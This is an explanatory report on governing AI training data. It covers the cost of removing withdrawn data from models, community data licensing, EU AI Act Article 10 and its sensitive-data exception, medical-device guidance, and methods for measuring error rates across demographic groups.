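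Removing a recording's influence from a trained model is much harder than deleting the recording from a dataset. Each change to the parameters during training depends on the earlier ones, so no separate part of the model contains one person's contribution. The only sure method is to retrain the model without that person's data. This may be affordable for a small speech recogniser, but not for a chatbot that cost $100 million to train.

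A developer can prepare for withdrawals by dividing the training data into, say, 20 parts, training a separate model on each part and averaging the models' answers. One withdrawal then requires retraining only one of the 20 models, which takes about 5% of the computation needed to retrain them all. But if 20 randomly chosen people withdraw, about 13 of the models will need retraining. The method also works poorly for groups with little data, since a group with 1,000 recordings supplies only about 50 to each model. Other methods adjust the finished model to cancel an example's influence. They take less computation, but it is difficult to prove that they remove all of that influence.

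Most developers can therefore honestly promise only to delete the original data and leave it out of the next model. Even that is difficult with open data, because the developer can't delete copies that other people have downloaded. A licence can require them to delete withdrawn examples, but the developer has few ways to check that they do.

### Data that communities control

Since one person's recording can affect a whole group, some organisations want communities to decide how others use their data. Mozilla Data Collective, a subsidiary of the Mozilla Foundation, lets communities share datasets on terms they choose. A community could allow free use in schools, charge companies, and forbid anyone to identify speakers by their voices. The collective's chief executive, E.M. Lewis-Jong, told the Associated Press that AI's "original sin" was training on language data scraped from the internet.

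Separate licences take time to negotiate. If each requires 20 hours of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour, it would cost $6,000. At African Next Voices' rate of $244 per hour of speech, that would add about 2.5% to the cost of a 1,000-hour collection and more than triple the cost of a ten-hour one. A standard set of licences would lower this expense and help the smallest languages most.

A community can refuse to license its data for a developer's next model, but it can stop the use of a model already trained on that data only if the contract allows it. Even then, a community with little money may struggle to enforce the contract against a large company in another country. It can also be hard to decide who speaks for a community. Village elders might license recordings for a use that younger speakers object to, and emigrants may want different things from people who stayed.

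The Gates Foundation's language data coalition, which includes Mozilla Data Collective, has to reconcile community control with open access. Its joint statement, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, calls for open licences but also for consent, local ownership and data sovereignty, meaning that a community or country decides what happens to its data. These aims can conflict. For example, under a standard Creative Commons licence, a community that stops offering a dataset can't take back the rights of people who already have it. A restrictive licence preserves the community's bargaining power, but that is useful only if somebody wants the data, and open data may attract more developers to a neglected language.

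The Coalition on Digital Impact's framework moves this choice to the planning stage. The coalition developed it with specialists in areas such as linguistics and Indigenous data governance. It requires community governance as well as technical readiness and cultural representation. The main burden is probably time, since people have to meet and agree on their aims before recording starts. Planning early makes sense because a community has the most control before it hands over its data. But the coalition has yet to turn the framework into a practical toolkit, so there is little evidence of how much time or money it takes to use, or how well companies would respect a community's decisions.

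### What the EU AI Act requires of training data

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, regulates the training data of systems it classifies as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of what they are used for, such as hiring, credit scoring or border control. Others are high-risk because they are part of products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices.

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires the data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used, such as travellers at a border, and must suit the place and setting where it will be used and how people behave there. A company that trained a fall detector in Finnish hospitals might therefore need more data before selling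 it for Greek homes.

Developers must also document and examine their choices. They have to consider:

- where the data came from and, for personal data, why someone first collected it
- what they assume the data measures
- whether they have enough suitable data
- what biases could endanger people or lead to illegal discrimination, and how to correct them
- what gaps prevent them from complying, and how to fill those gaps

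The article singles out biases in systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. A chatbot trained to match its own usage logs can have this kind of bias, although most chatbots are not high-risk systems.

Article 10 does not define "sufficiently representative" or set minimum numbers. A developer could argue for proportional sampling, equal sampling or enough data for equal accuracy, depending on the system's purpose. Several datasets can meet the requirements together, so a developer may combine open data with targeted collection.

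Technical standards should eventually give more detail, and a developer who follows an official standard is presumed to comply. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only one had appeared, a standard on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems.

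Partly because of these delays, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It took effect in July 2026.

| Rule | Date from which it applies |
|---|---|
| Permission to process sensitive data to correct bias | Already applies |
| Article 10, for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 10, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
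| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

As of December 2026, Article 10 does not yet bind any developer. When it does, it will not apply to systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly or they are intended for public authorities. A company could release a hiring tool in November 2027 and, without significantly changing its design, never have to show that the training data was representative. This exemption should matter less over time, since few companies can sell an unchanged AI product for long.

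### Permission to process sensitive data

A developer who wants to show that a hiring tool works equally well for every ethnic group needs to know the ethnicity of the people in the data. European data protection law generally forbids processing this information unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent. The protected categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not age or gender. Developers therefore tend to avoid recording the attributes that would reveal some of the most serious gaps in performance.

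The AI Act's Article 4a provides a narrow exception. Developers of high-risk systems may process sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only under these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The developer limits reuse of the data and protects people's identities, for example by replacing their names with codes.
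- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents it.
- No other organisation receives or sees the data.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the storage period ends if that comes first.
- The developer records why it needed the sensitive data.

The exception used to cover only developers of high-risk systems. The European Union has now extended it to organisations that use those systems and to developers and users of other AI, including speech recognisers and chatbots. They may rely on it where bias could affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, but the article does not require them to look for such bias.

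According to a National Law Review article, the EU's data protection bodies recommended in January 2026 that the extension keep the test of strict necessity, with a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards. Their caution is reasonable, because a leaked list of people by ethnicity or religion could do great harm.

The conditions can make good testing harder. A developer who deletes the data after correcting one model can't use it to check the next. The ban on sharing also makes it difficult to hire an outside auditor. But an explanatory passage in the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, says developers may use certified outside services to verify their data. Such a service might have to work with less sensitive data or rely on another legal basis, such as consent.

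Targeted collection has an advantage over crawled data because a recruiter can ask people for their ethnicity and for explicit consent to use the answer in testing. IBM could not have asked the people whose faces it copied from Flickr without first tracing them.

### Guidance for medical devices

The American rules for medical devices are also unfinished. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, in January 2025. Its cover states that its recommendations are not binding. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finalising it a priority for the following 12 months.

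According to *AI as health care*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the agency expects developers to test safety and performance across representative populations, deal with bias early, and monitor the device after its release. Monitoring matters because a model can become less accurate when a hospital's patients or equipment change.

Mondaq's *Health Canada releases guiding principles on artificial intelligence and machine learning* describes ten principles that the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators issued together in October 2021. One is that datasets and participants in clinical studies should represent the intended patients. Canada issued its own final guidance in February 2025, according to BLG's *Health Canada’s evolving regulatory framework for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2025).

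A company that sells a device in both Europe and America can't yet know exactly what evidence regulators in each will require. The European Commission has until August 2027 to specify where existing product law protects people well enough to limit parts of the AI Act, including Article 10. But a developer who waits for every rule may find the data expensive to repair. Recording each patient's age, sex and hospital from the start takes little work, while tracing the patients several years later could be impossible.

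### Testing groups without recording who belongs to them

Developers who lack data on sensitive attributes such as ethnicity often guess them from names, addresses or faces, and wrong guesses can hide how much worse a model works for a minority. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 20% of words wrong for a minority and 5% for everyone else. The minority makes up 1,000 of the 10,000 users, and all users speak the same number of words. A program that guesses ethnicity from names correctly labels 80% of the minority, but also labels 10% of everyone else as belonging to it. The labelled group then contains 800 people from the minority and 900 others. If error rates within the minority and within the rest don't depend on how people were labelled, the recogniser appears to get about 12% of words wrong for the minority and 5% for everyone else, a gap of about 7 percentage points instead of 15.

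| Users | Number | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Actual minority | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 5.0% |
| People the program labels as minority | 1,700 | 12.1% |
| People it labels as everyone else | 8,300 | 5.4% |

More than half of the people labelled as minority do not belong to the minority, so the measured gap is less than 7 percentage points instead of 15. The program also overestimates the minority's size by 70%. A developer who used these figures to plan data collection would overestimate the group's size and underestimate its need for better data.

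If the developer knows how often the guesses are wrong, it can correct the figures with simple algebra, as long as the program's mistakes are unrelated to the recogniser's. They may be related if, for example, members of the minority with majority-sounding names also tend to have milder accents. Guessing doesn't avoid the legal problem either, because data protection law can treat a guess about someone's ethnicity as sensitive data.

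Asking people is more accurate, but some will refuse. Suppose half of a group answer, and the model's error rate is 10% for them and 30% for those who decline. The developer will measure 10%, although the true rate for the whole group is 20%. People who distrust the company may be less likely both to answer and to have had their voices in its earlier training data.

A developer can also estimate a group's error rate by comparing places, without learning anything about individuals. Suppose the group makes up 80% of users in one district, where the error rate is 17%, and 20% in another, where it is 8%. A straight line through these two points implies an error rate of 20% for the group and 5% for everyone else. But if older phones account for three of the 17 percentage points in the first district, the real figures are 16% and 6%. The method needs many districts and good information about how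 else they differ.

A separate organisation can hold the attributes used to group people. The developer sends it a code for each person and the model's errors, and gets back only an error rate for each group. An error rate for two people could reveal how the model did on each of them, so the organisation has to withhold results for very small groups, which remain the hardest to check.

A small group of recruited people who state their own attributes and consent to the use of that information in testing is usually the most reliable starting point. The developer can also use this group to improve cheaper methods, such as a program that guesses ethnicity from names. Running the program on the group lets the developer estimate how often it is wrong and correct the figures for everyone else, without asking millions of users for their ethnicity.
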